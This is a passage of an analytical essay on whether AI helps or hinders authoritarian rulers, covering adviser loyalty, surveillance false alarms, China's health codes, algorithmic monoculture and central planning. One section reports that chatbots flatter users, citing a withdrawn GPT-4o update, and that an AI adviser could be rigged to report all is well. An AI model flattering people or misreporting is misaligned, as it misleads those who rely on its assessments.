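A ruler also depends on what his officials tell him. Officials whose careers depend on a number have a strong reason to falsify it, as some did when they reported imaginary harvests to Mao Zedong. Software trained on falsified figures will reproduce the errors. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI could make dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. They also warn that it could undermine autocracies by reinforcing "their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

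The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose a ruler wrongly believes a region is disloyal and sends more police there. The police record more offences because they are looking harder, and a model trained on the records recommends sending still more police. The same can happen in a democracy, but journalists and opposition politicians there have more freedom to point it out.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausible, but not something to stake one's life on. AI can also catch officials who lie, for example by using satellite images to show that a field is empty or location records to show that a policeman never made his patrol. AI should therefore help a ruler more with lies about crops and patrols than with lies about public opinion, which can't be observed this way.

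#### Why repressive rulers choose poor advisers

The ruler may also have chosen advisers who are unlikely to notice his mistakes. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain this with a model of a ruler who does not know whether he is vulnerable in a given year. If he is, he can stay in power only by adopting a safe policy that he would otherwise avoid. He appoints an adviser to find out, but the adviser may secretly sympathise with the opposition and can betray the ruler by telling him he is safe when he is not.

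A competent adviser is more dangerous because he can be surer that betrayal will work. Let q be the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, θ the chance that the adviser judges this correctly, w the adviser's wage for loyalty, and z his punishment if he betrays a ruler who survives. An adviser who sees signs of danger will betray the ruler if his reward from the opposition would be greater than

w + (1 − q)(1 − θ)(w + z) / (qθ).

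Suppose the ruler has a 20% chance of being vulnerable (q = 0.2), the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time concludes that the ruler is vulnerable, he can be 69% sure of it, and would betray him for any reward above 3.2. An adviser who is right 60% of the time can be 27% sure, and would need a reward above 14.3. The less accurate adviser is safer to employ, but he will often fail to notice danger.

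Repression makes a ruler care more about his own safety. Egorov and Sonin reason that a ruler who has killed opponents can expect to die if he loses power, because his successor would be afraid of letting him return. He therefore prefers loyal advisers to competent ones, so he gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. Each act of repression may reduce the immediate threat but make a disastrous mistake more likely later.

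Egorov and Sonin point to Putin's appointment of as many as seven former bodyguards to senior posts before the invasion of Ukraine, the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands, and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. These examples illustrate the theory but don't test it, since they were chosen because they ended badly, and Egorov and Sonin accept that one can find reasons why each decision looked sensible at the time. The decline is not inevitable. In Spain, Francisco Franco brought in competent economic reformers in the late 1950s, well into his rule, though only after repression had fallen sharply.

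#### Would an AI adviser be more honest?

AI might give rulers competent advice without the greater risk of disloyalty that comes with competent advisers. A system with no career and no friends in the opposition would gain nothing from the ruler's fall, so he could safely use the most accurate one available. If so, AI would help repressive rulers most, because they now get the worst advice.

However, the ruler would still have to trust the people who build and maintain the system. An engineer who sympathises with the opposition could make it falsely show that all is well, and the ruler might not be able to tell. He would then face the same choice between loyal and competent people when hiring engineers. Loyal engineers could also mislead him, out of fear of being held responsible for results that show he is hated.

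Chatbots also tend to flatter. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Ordinary users had complained in public, and a ruler's private system would lack that correction.

The audit in Fortune suggests that a ruler who consulted a commercial model in his own language would get a rosier description of his country than an English speaker would, apparently because the model had learned from his state media. He could then mistake his own propaganda for an independent opinion.

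None of this directly shows that AI has caused a ruler to make a worse decision. A government could train a model to produce blunt assessments and test its forecasts against events, but somebody would have to tell the ruler when the model was right and he was wrong. The historian Ruth Ben-Ghiat argues in The New York Times (2026) that autocrats who have cut themselves off from expert advice often respond to failure by taking greater risks.

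### Letting people speak, within limits

Rulers can learn what people think without giving up control, and many did so long before AI. Some governments run opinion polls whose results only officials may see, or set up petition systems. Farrell explains that these governments want to know what the public thinks without letting members of the public learn what others think.

Partly free elections work differently, because the opposition also learns from them. In Gehlbach and colleagues' game, the ruler can rig an election and still keep a victory believable. At x = 0.4, after a show of support, his best design is an election that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular ruler wins 71% of the time. If he rigged it any further, the opposition would ignore the result and challenge him anyway. This election raises his chance of survival from 72% to 92%, compared with 88% for an AI system that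 gave him accurate information in private, because the election also persuades his opponents.

Elections may not make the regime less repressive. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), the published version of the paper, concludes that manipulating information can allow more repression. Using the same numbers, a ruler who could not raise x above 0.64 would choose 0.286 without elections and 0.5 with them. He would accept a 15% chance of losing power because crackdowns would be easier when he needed them.

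A ruler who holds real elections can also lose power. Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile both had to step down after votes they had expected to manage. Ceaușescu avoided that risk by allowing only approved "national front" candidates, but he then could learn nothing about public opinion from the results.

Tolerating some criticism is less dangerous. Research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, listed in King's *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls* (2024), found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government but silenced expression that could bring people together to act. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes this as a way for the central government to keep the internet as a source of information while preventing people from using it to free themselves. *How Authoritarianism Transforms*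 recounts the political scientist Seva Gunitsky's similar argument that social media can give autocrats more accurate information about their people.

AI makes these sources more valuable because a language model can sort millions of complaints by subject and place, far more than clerks could ever read. David Yang, in *China Autocracy 2.0*, contrasts older autocracies, which ruled by fear and learned little, with modern China, which also uses economic incentives to win support. People who expect to benefit from the government's policies have less to fear from telling it where those policies are failing.

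But people will report only some problems, even when the government wants to hear about them. In a study of Weibo that ProMarket describes, only a third of the officials charged with corruption had ever appeared in a post about corruption. The government also posts many messages of its own. Weibo said in 2012 that government offices and officials ran about 50,000 accounts, but the researchers estimated 600,000. A model that measured public opinion from Weibo posts would have to exclude the ones from these accounts.

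These sources of information also depend on restraint by those in power, which becomes harder as control becomes easier. In the game, elections are no longer worth holding once x exceeds about 0.66, because the ruler prefers to mobilise. Petitions lose their value if local police can stop petitioners, and the central government's own Golden Shield system helped police do this.

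## False alarms, missed threats and failures that hit everyone at once

Software that looks for a government's opponents typically gives each person a risk score. Even a government with good information about its people has to choose the score at which the police step in. If it sets a lower score, the police will miss fewer real opponents but accuse more innocent people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that better AI cannot remove it.

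They give three reasons. First, real opponents are rare, so most alarms are false. Second, people learn to avoid whatever attracts attention, so a model trained on last month's data is soon out of date. Third, officials distort the data by hiding bad news and by exaggerating threats when their superiors demand vigilance, while the companies that sell the software overstate its reliability.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments in this position to tighten control at sensitive moments and then loosen it abruptly when people become too angry. They call these swings "threshold whiplash".

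### How many innocent people would an accurate system accuse?

Suppose a city has a million people, 100 of whom are real opponents, and the police have a system that correctly classifies 99% of opponents and 99% of everyone else. It flags 99 opponents. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999 innocent people. Anyone it flags has less than a 1% chance of being an opponent. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same error rate would wrongly flag about 14 million people.

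The share of flagged people who are opponents depends on the rate of false alarms, which better software can reduce. If the system wrongly flagged 1 innocent person in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, it would flag about 100 innocent people along with the 99 opponents, so about half the people it flagged would be opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian's claim that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events" is therefore too strong.

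A government can reduce false alarms by raising its current system's threshold or by getting a more accurate system. The table compares these options, assuming that scores in each group follow a bell curve and that a more accurate system moves the curves further apart.

| System | Threshold | Opponents flagged, out of 100 | Innocents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (can be 80% right on both groups) | Low | 80 | 199,980 |
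| Weak | High | 2 | 100 |
| Strong (can be 99% right on both groups) | Low | 99 | 9,999 |
| Strong | High | 82 | 100 |
| Very strong | High | 99 | 100 |

Raising the threshold makes the weak system almost useless, but with the strong system the police miss only 17 of the 99 opponents they would otherwise have caught. Better software makes the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats much milder but doesn't remove it, because even the best system makes some mistakes.

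The dispute is therefore mostly about how accurate such systems can become. The 99% figure is illustrative and was not measured on a working system. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at recognising people whose pictures are already on file, but think it is far less reliable at finding unknown opponents among millions. One reason to agree is that such software is trained largely on past arrests, and with only 100 opponents per million people, the police will have arrested few real opponents.

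When opponents adapt, the system misses more of them without raising fewer false alarms. If half of them learned to look ordinary, the strong system at its low threshold would catch about 50 of the 100 and still flag 9,999 innocent people. The police could respond by treating a phone left at home as suspicious, but that would also flag many innocent people who forgot theirs.

#### Checking the alarms

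A second check could help as much as better software. Suppose the police examined all 10,098 people whom the strong system had flagged, using another method that was also 99% accurate and made unrelated mistakes. That would leave 98 opponents and about 100 innocent people. At 20 minutes per person, the checks would take about 3,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for two officers, which a city of a million could manage. But if the system raised as many new alarms every day, the police would need more than 400 officers to check them. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that such bottlenecks remove the speed that made AI attractive.

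In practice, the mistakes are probably related. An officer who looks at the same phone records as the software may draw the same wrong conclusion, and he will probably be in more trouble for releasing a real opponent than for detaining an innocent person.

#### Rulers who do not mind punishing innocents

A ruler could also skip the checks and detain everyone the system flags. With the strong system at its low threshold, he would detain 101 innocent people for each opponent. A ruler who found this acceptable would face no dilemma, at least at first.

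Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that false accusations create grievances and teach people that obedience won't keep them safe. But obedience is still much safer than opposition at these error rates, because an opponent has a 99% chance of being caught and a loyal person has a 1% chance of being falsely accused.

The grievances are a more serious problem. If each of the 9,999 innocent people had ten close friends and relatives, up to a tenth of the city would be close to someone the police had wrongly detained. Hager and Krakowski's evidence from communist Poland suggests that this kind of anger can outweigh fear.

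A ruler can limit the anger by directing the system at a small minority, as China has done with the Uyghurs, or by choosing a milder penalty than prison. Stopping people from travelling takes few government resources and attracts less attention than arresting them. During the Covid pandemic, China built a system that could stop most of its population from travelling.

### China's health codes

The payment company Alipay first developed the health code for the city government of Hangzhou. According to Chen's *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance* (2024), people entered their health information and travel history in an app. An algorithm combined this with data from public services, estimated how likely each person was to have caught the virus, and gave them a green, yellow or red code. People with yellow or red codes had to quarantine at home or in a special facility. At its peak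 the system covered more than 900 million people. Private and voluntary organisations, rather than the state police, did most of the frontline enforcement.

The codes were meant to find infected people rather than opponents, but they too triggered a penalty at a threshold and produced false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a March 2020 news report about people who had to quarantine because of errors in a phone company's location data. People with red codes often got no explanation and had no workable way to appeal.

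Even so, Chen found little resistance at first. *Emotional Evaluation of Digital Governance Technologies by Social Media Users* (2025) also found popular support for the codes on Weibo, though censorship makes Weibo an unreliable guide to opinion. People may tolerate many false alarms from a system if they fear what it is meant to detect.

In 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the health codes against bank depositors for reasons unrelated to the virus. Four rural banks had stopped customers from withdrawing their savings in April, and depositors were travelling to the city to protest. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, officials gave red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were already in Zhengzhou. The codes of four relatives registered in one woman's household turned red as well. Her family's codes turned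 green again the same day, after heavy media coverage. The city later punished five officials and said that the two most senior had acted "without authorization".

A more accurate system would not have prevented this, because the officials knew the depositors were not infected. The central government had given local officials a way to confine people, and they used it for their own purposes. National guidelines issued in December 2020 contained no clear rules against using the codes for social control, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Covid-19 health code system is ripe for abuse*.

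Punishing the officials didn't restore trust. Three weeks later, Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that more depositors' codes had turned red, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* gave no confirmed cause. The codes didn't end the protests either. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a report that a demonstration over the frozen accounts ended in violence that July.

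They argue that failures like these can destroy what they call the "panopticon bluff". People obey partly because they believe the authorities can see everything, so they may become bolder when they find out that the system is fallible or corrupt. *Knowing is disturbing* provides some indirect support for this. In its survey experiment, Chinese participants became less supportive of digital control after learning more about it. But people can support a system less without fearing it less. Someone who learns that an official can confine him to his home by changing a colour on his phone may hate the system more and still be less willing to defy it.

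### Why did China abandon zero-COVID?

The health codes were part of zero-COVID, the Chinese government's policy of stopping every outbreak through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. The government kept the policy for nearly three years and then abandoned it within weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this reversal as their main example of threshold whiplash. In their account, anger at arbitrary restrictions led to the "white paper" protests of November 2022, and the government then gave in to the protesters.

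However, the government had started to relax the policy before the protests, as The Diplomat's *Decoding China’s COVID-19 Policy U-Turn* (2022) pointed out at the time. The main events were:

- **10–11 November:** The party leadership approved and published 20 measures that eased some restrictions.
- **13–20 November:** The city of Shijiazhuang ended mandatory testing, but infections rose and it brought the tests back a week later.
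- **24–28 November:** An apartment fire in Urumqi led to nationwide protests against lockdowns.
- **7 December:** The government announced ten further measures, and local officials soon dropped almost all restrictions.
- **26 December:** The government formally accepted what local officials had done.

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, thinks China ended the zero-COVID policy mainly because it was costly and was failing against the new Omicron variant. By early December 2022, manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row. Pei estimates that the policy added 229 billion yuan to health spending that year, and local governments paid most of it. The leadership also had less political reason to continue after the October party congress gave Xi Jinping a third term.

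Pei thinks the protests turned a gradual exit into a sudden one but did not threaten the party's rule. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, gave them more weight, calling them a major political factor. The state news agency Xinhua traced the change to the meeting on 10 November, according to The Spectator, but the party has an obvious interest in denying that protesters forced it to change policy.

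Monitoring systems can fail when their targets become common as well as when they are rare, as China's COVID controls did during the Omicron wave. The political scientist Deborah Seligsohn, quoted in ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID*, says that before Omicron a person's code stayed green as long as they kept to areas without cases, which let many people live almost normally. Omicron caused so many infections that testing no longer caught people in time, and lockdowns multiplied. Software for finding isolated dissidents could likewise fail if dissent became common, because the police could not act against everyone it correctly flagged.

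Officials' fears may explain the swing from strict lockdowns to none better than any software threshold does. The Diplomat's *How Beijing Accidentally Ended the Zero COVID Policy* (2023) argues that the central government wanted to relax the policy gradually. When it sent conflicting signals in November, most local officials kept their lockdowns because leniency seemed more dangerous to their careers. After the ten measures in December, they feared being left behind and stopped enforcing even the home quarantine that the measures still required.

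Pei thinks the change was more deliberate than that. He infers from shifts in official language that Xi decided at an unannounced meeting on 27 November to end zero-COVID. Both accounts could be partly right, since Xi may have decided to end the policy and local officials may still have moved faster than he intended.

The Diplomat finds the same behaviour in Mao's Great Leap Forward. Local officials pursued radical economic policies even harder after Mao purged his critics in 1959, and they didn't conclude that the campaign was over until moderate leaders gained influence in 1962. Sudden swings in policy can therefore happen without AI. The health codes may have helped the government enforce zero-COVID for longer than it otherwise could have, but the policy's reversal is weak evidence that badly calibrated software makes a regime unstable.

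#### Fragile or adaptable?

The regime survived the reversal without facing a serious challenge. It dropped a policy closely associated with its leader and turned its attention to the economy. Pei considers this evidence of pragmatism, but he also says the overcentralised system could not correct its course until the very end.

Chinese society fared much worse. Officials could have stocked up on fever medicine, vaccinated more elderly people or added hospital beds, but Pei explains that any preparation for reopening might have looked like disloyalty. They had about a year to learn from Australia and New Zealand, which had ended their own zero-COVID policies in 2021. A senior Chinese epidemiologist estimated that 80% of the population caught the virus between early December and mid-January. The government reported nearly 60,000 deaths in hospital, while academic models suggest that 1 to 1.5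 million people died in two months.

The episode therefore shows that the regime was resilient, but that its institutions were too rigid to prepare for a change many doctors expected. The regime could survive correcting its mistake late because other people suffered most of the harm.

### When every agency depends on one system

Hospitals across China were overwhelmed at about the same time, partly because local governments had all followed the same signals from higher levels of government. Shared software can also spread one failure to every place that uses it.

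Suppose ten government agencies each have their own AI system, and each system has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. Then suppose all ten share one system with the same 5% chance of failing. The expected number of agencies that lose their system in a year is the same in both cases, but when they share one, either all ten lose it or none do.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared system |
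|---|---|---|
| Expected number of agencies affected in a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one agency is affected | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more are affected | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The shared system would work without failure in 19 years out of 20, so it would usually look more reliable. Whether it is safer depends on how the agencies' work fits together. If they can cover for one another until three are out of action, separate systems are safer. If work passes from one agency to the next, so that a single failure stops all of it, the shared system is much safer.

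An outage in July 2024 showed how widely a shared failure can spread. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The fault had nothing to do with AI, and thousands of organisations had each chosen CrowdStrike without a central authority requiring it.

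#### Shared mistakes

A system can also make the same mistake everywhere while it is working normally. If ten agencies share software that is 99% accurate, all ten will miss the same one opponent in 100. If they use ten equally accurate systems with unrelated errors, almost no opponent escapes all ten, but each innocent person has a 9.6% chance of being flagged by at least one agency, compared with 1% under the shared system. Sharing reduces the number of people who are wrongly flagged, but those people are flagged by all ten agencies and can't turn to one that has cleared them.

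One of the Henan depositors may have experienced something similar. She lived in Qingdao, and her code for Zhengzhou turned red in June 2022. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she told Sixth Tone that she had not left home.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that grow a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can make decisions worse even if nothing breaks. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

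For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. Under one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, each firm does slightly better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both use it, their two hires are worth 2.466 in total on average, compared with 2.483 if both rely on humans. When the firms share the algorithm's ranking, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list, so a mistake in the ranking can affect both hires. A separate human evaluator would judge the remaining candidates independently.

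The loss in this example is less than 1%, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a loss can occur, but not that it is usually large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

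Raghavan himself has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one, though not necessarily the same people. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect when there is only one algorithm to examine.

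Hedden and Raghavan's argument about jobs does not carry over well to surveillance, because a government has no fixed number of suspects to find and can flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. They accept that with a fixed threshold, a candidate is more likely to be hired somewhere if firms use different algorithms. Similarly, a person whom one agency wrongly considers dangerous has a better chance of fair treatment from another if the two agencies use different software.

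#### Different models can make the same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers may not be enough to prevent shared mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

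Even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection that separate systems provide. Suppose each of the ten agencies' systems still has a 5% chance of failing each year, but one percentage point of that risk comes from a model that all ten use. The chance of losing all ten in a year is then about 1%, compared with about 1 in 10 trillion if they failed independently.

### Would a central government build in backups?

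Centralised control can run on more than one program. A government could keep a full backup system. If each system had a 5% chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent and always overlapped when both occurred, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. The government could also test each update on one agency before giving it to the others. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one "ensemble", which could perform at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better. They are not sure this is practical. An ensemble would also do more to correct bad judgments than to prevent outages, because it could itself go down.

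A central government might even be better than a market at keeping methods varied. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, neither firm has a reason to give up the shared algorithm on its own, although both would gain if they both did. A central government could order some agencies to use different methods. It would also have a strong reason to, since it would bear the consequences of a national failure, whereas an individual agency may consider only how the choice affects itself.

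Rulers also have reason to fear the people who run a single system, as they do the engineers behind an AI adviser. Many dictators have kept rival security services so that none could overthrow them. Services that distrust one another are likely to use different informants, data and software, but they also hide information from one another, which defeats much of the purpose of centralisation.

The officials who would have to build the backups may gain little from them. A backup costs money every year and may not be needed until decades after the people who paid for it have moved on. Independent systems also contradict one another, and each contradiction is evidence that some official or supplier was wrong. In 2022, Chinese officials were afraid to stock up on fever medicine because doing so might suggest that they doubted the leader's policy. An official who proposed a backup for the leader's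 favourite surveillance system could face the same suspicion.

Disorganisation may give China some protection from failures that hit everyone at once. Most cities had their own health codes, and the security bureaucracy is still fragmented. If Beijing's AI platforms overcome those divisions, the authorities will find it easier to follow one person across the country, but a single error could also spread further.

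## Whether one centre with AI can direct a complex economy

A government that directs most of a society must decide what its factories make and where its grain goes, which is a broader task than sorting people to find its opponents. Mistakes about grain can also kill far more people than mistakes about dissidents. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether any central authority could make such decisions well. Doubters usually argued that the centre could not know enough, a problem AI might help with.

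The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920 by arguing that planners without market prices have no sensible way to compare costs. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) recounts one of his examples, the building of a railway. A tunnel might need more steel and a detour more labour, and without prices the planners cannot tell which would cost society less.

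The case against central direction has since come to rest on three claims:

- The calculation is too large. Even planners who knew every fact could not work out a good plan in time.
- The facts are dispersed. Workers, managers and customers each know things that nobody has written down, and that they may be unable to put into words.
- People misreport what they know, because the planners' decisions affect them.

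A faster computer answers only the claim about calculation, so it matters which of these problems has caused central plans to fail.

### Can a computer work out the plan?

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error. They would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left unsold, much as a market does. By 1967 he thought a computer could replace the trial and error. Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* quotes his proposal to put the equations on a computer and get the solution "in less than a second". Lange still expected planners to need markets for problems too complex for any computer.

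Cottrell and Cockshott revived the case for planning in a different form, proposing to value each product by the labour time needed to make it and to let consumers' choices guide what factories produce. They argued that the Western computers of 1993 could already do the necessary calculations with well-chosen algorithms.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi was much less optimistic. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated the cost of finding the best plan by linear programming, a method that assumes each extra unit of a product takes the same inputs as the last. Suppose the planners have n quantities to choose and m limits to respect, such as the available steel and labour. The best algorithms he knew of were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to

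(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is how far the answer may be from the best possible plan. If m grows in step with n, the work grows roughly as n^3.5.

In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, by the economist Alec Nove's count. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could compute a plan for that many products in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planners must treat the same product in each place as a separate quantity. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and computing one plan would take 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which is roughly a thousand years.

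If the work grows as n^3.5, a computer a thousand times faster can solve a problem only about seven times larger in the same time, since 1,000^(1/3.5) is about 7.2. A computer a million times faster could solve one about 52 times larger.

#### Which shortcuts help?

Accepting a rougher plan saves little time. By Shalizi's formula, planners who settled for a plan within 1% of the best, rather than within 0.1%, would cut the time by only a third.

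But the formula gives an upper limit that covers even the hardest problems, and a real economy is easier to handle because most products directly use only a few of the others. If 12 million products each used 100 inputs, a table showing which product uses which would have only 1.2 billion of its 144 trillion entries filled. A computer could then work out each product's labour content by repeated approximation, with the time for each round growing only in proportion to the number of filled entries.

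This makes Cottrell and Cockshott's claim plausible but does not refute Shalizi's. Shalizi's estimate was for finding the best combination of all possible production methods, which is much harder than adding up the labour used by existing methods.

Planners could also divide the economy into regions. A thousand regional plans with 12 million quantities each would take about 17 minutes in total at one second per plan. However, each plan would ignore what the other regions needed, and Shalizi points out that all production competes for the same limited supply of labour. The regions could signal their shortages to one another through prices, but they would then behave much like firms in a market, and the government would no longer be directing everything from one plan, even if it owned everything.

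Fixed costs make an economy harder to plan. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a lot to run even if the plane is almost empty, and no general method can quickly find the best plan when such costs are common. Fixed costs also cause problems in markets, where they tend to produce monopolies. But a plan can be useful without being close to the best possible one. Shalizi's thousand years is the time needed to compute a near-perfect plan, which no economy has ever had.

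A harder problem is deciding what the computer should maximise. Someone has to decide how many towels are worth giving up for another nappy, and make the same kind of decision for millions of other pairs of products. A company can compare products by profit, but a planner for a whole economy would have to invent most of the answers. Shalizi doubts that a dictator or a voting public could form real preferences about so many things. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* avoids the problem by taking the desired mix of products as given.

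### Facts that nobody has written down

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could ever give planners the facts they were supposed to calculate from. He thought this was a bigger problem than the size of the calculation. He was thinking of what he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is standing idle.

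Statistics leave out much of this because officials must combine items that differ in quality or location to report a total, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because of change. If nothing changed, a planner could spend years collecting facts and then follow the same plan for decades. In a changing economy, some of the facts will be out of date before they reach the planner.

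Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to report it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears and the price rises. People who use tin economise and makers of substitutes produce more, although almost none of them know why tin became scarcer.

Some of Hayek's successors concluded that computers were irrelevant. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, the economist Don Lavoie argued that the difficulty lies in setting up the equations at all, so there would be no point in worrying about how to solve them. Cottrell and Cockshott disagree, and they are right that computing power makes some difference, because planners who can process only a few thousand totals have to discard local detail even when somebody has recorded it.

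#### Why people mislead the planners

Even recorded information may be false. Suppose a Soviet factory can make 120 tractors a year, and the planners base next year's target on this year's output. The manager has good reason to make only 100 and say he can't make more, because a lower target makes next year's bonus easier to earn. This problem resembles the dictator's dilemma, but it can arise without fear.

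Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with such lies. Random errors tend to cancel out over many reports, but if every manager understates what his factory can do, more reports will not correct the total. Soviet planners also had to clean their data before modelling, and one researcher quoted in *Optimizing things in the USSR* complained that this took 90% of his time.

People lie in markets too, but a customer who distrusts one supplier can often try another. If a region has only one tractor factory, a planner who distrusts it has to send an inspector, who may also have reasons to lie.

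### What happened when governments tried computers

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to manage the Soviet economy. The project became known as OGAS. He wanted one main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 others in large cities, and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

The Soviet leadership refused to fund the full network in 1970. The finance minister opposed it, and ministries did not want a rival body to control their information. The ministries then built many separate, often incompatible computer systems. Shalizi quotes a passage from Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* in which a fictional critic calculates that a scheme like Glushkov's would need a hundred million years of computing. OGAS failed mainly because officials would not give up control, so no one found out whether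 it would have worked.

In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, which was taking over much of the country's industry, hired the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a smaller system, which became Project Cybersyn. Factories sent daily figures by telex (a network of connected typewriters) to Santiago, where software on a mainframe computer checked them for unusual changes. It warned the factory first and alerted higher officials only if the problem continued.

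In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government. Officials used the telex network to find out where goods were running short and direct the trucks that were still working. Cybersyn ended after Augusto Pinochet's military coup in September 1973. Much of it was unfinished, and its best-known feature, a futuristic control room, never went into regular use.

Neither project is a fair test of central planning by computer. The strike suggests that fast communication can help a government keep supplies moving during a crisis. But the telex messages came from people who wanted to help, and factories under Cybersyn were supposed to solve most problems themselves, so Cybersyn's usefulness is weak evidence that a centre could direct people who did not want to cooperate.

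### Making society simple enough to govern

Planners can also try to change society so that they need to know less about it, as the political scientist James C. Scott described in his 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. His term "legibility" means the degree to which a society has been put into standard categories that a central authority can read and act on. Permanent surnames, land registers and uniform weights made it easier to tax and conscript people, and also to vaccinate them and deliver their letters.

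Scott's main example is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials who wanted a predictable income from timber began to replace mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, usually Norway spruce, and to clear the undergrowth. The new forests were easy to count and at first very productive, but the second generation often grew badly. The officials had treated the undergrowth, dead wood and insects as irrelevant, but the soil depended on them.

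Scott argued that simplified plans fail in the same way when they destroy unrecognised informal arrangements they depend on. A factory's rulebook never covers everything workers do, so production slows when they protest by following the rules exactly. He called the practical knowledge that fills such gaps *metis*, a Greek word for cunning or skill. One example is a farmer's sense of when a particular field is ready for planting.

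Simplification alone does not cause a disaster. In Scott's account, the worst cases also involved great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. He chose projects that had failed, such as Soviet collective farms and forced villages in Tanzania, so his book cannot show how often simplification fails.

AI could reduce the need to simplify. A foresters' office with clerks and ledgers had to treat a forest as so many units of timber, but software can keep a separate record of every tree. It can also read a village's handwritten notes without forcing everyone to use the same form. However, AI also makes it easier to inspect people, so a government might use it to enforce a simple plan more thoroughly instead of using the extra detail to make a better plan.

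### The Great Leap famine

From 1959 to 1961, famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in China, most of them in the countryside. It came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country rapidly. Villagers farmed collectively, ate in communal kitchens and could not legally store or trade their own grain. The central government decided how much grain to take for the cities, exports and reserves.

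In the most detailed test of how this system contributed to the deaths, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, used data on 19 provinces, which had about 77% of China's population and 87% of the famine deaths. They first calculated how much food was left in the countryside after the government took its share, which in 1959 was about 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimated that people needed 804 calories to stay alive and 1,871 to do heavy work and raise healthy children. On average, villages kept almost three times as much food as they needed to prevent mass starvation.

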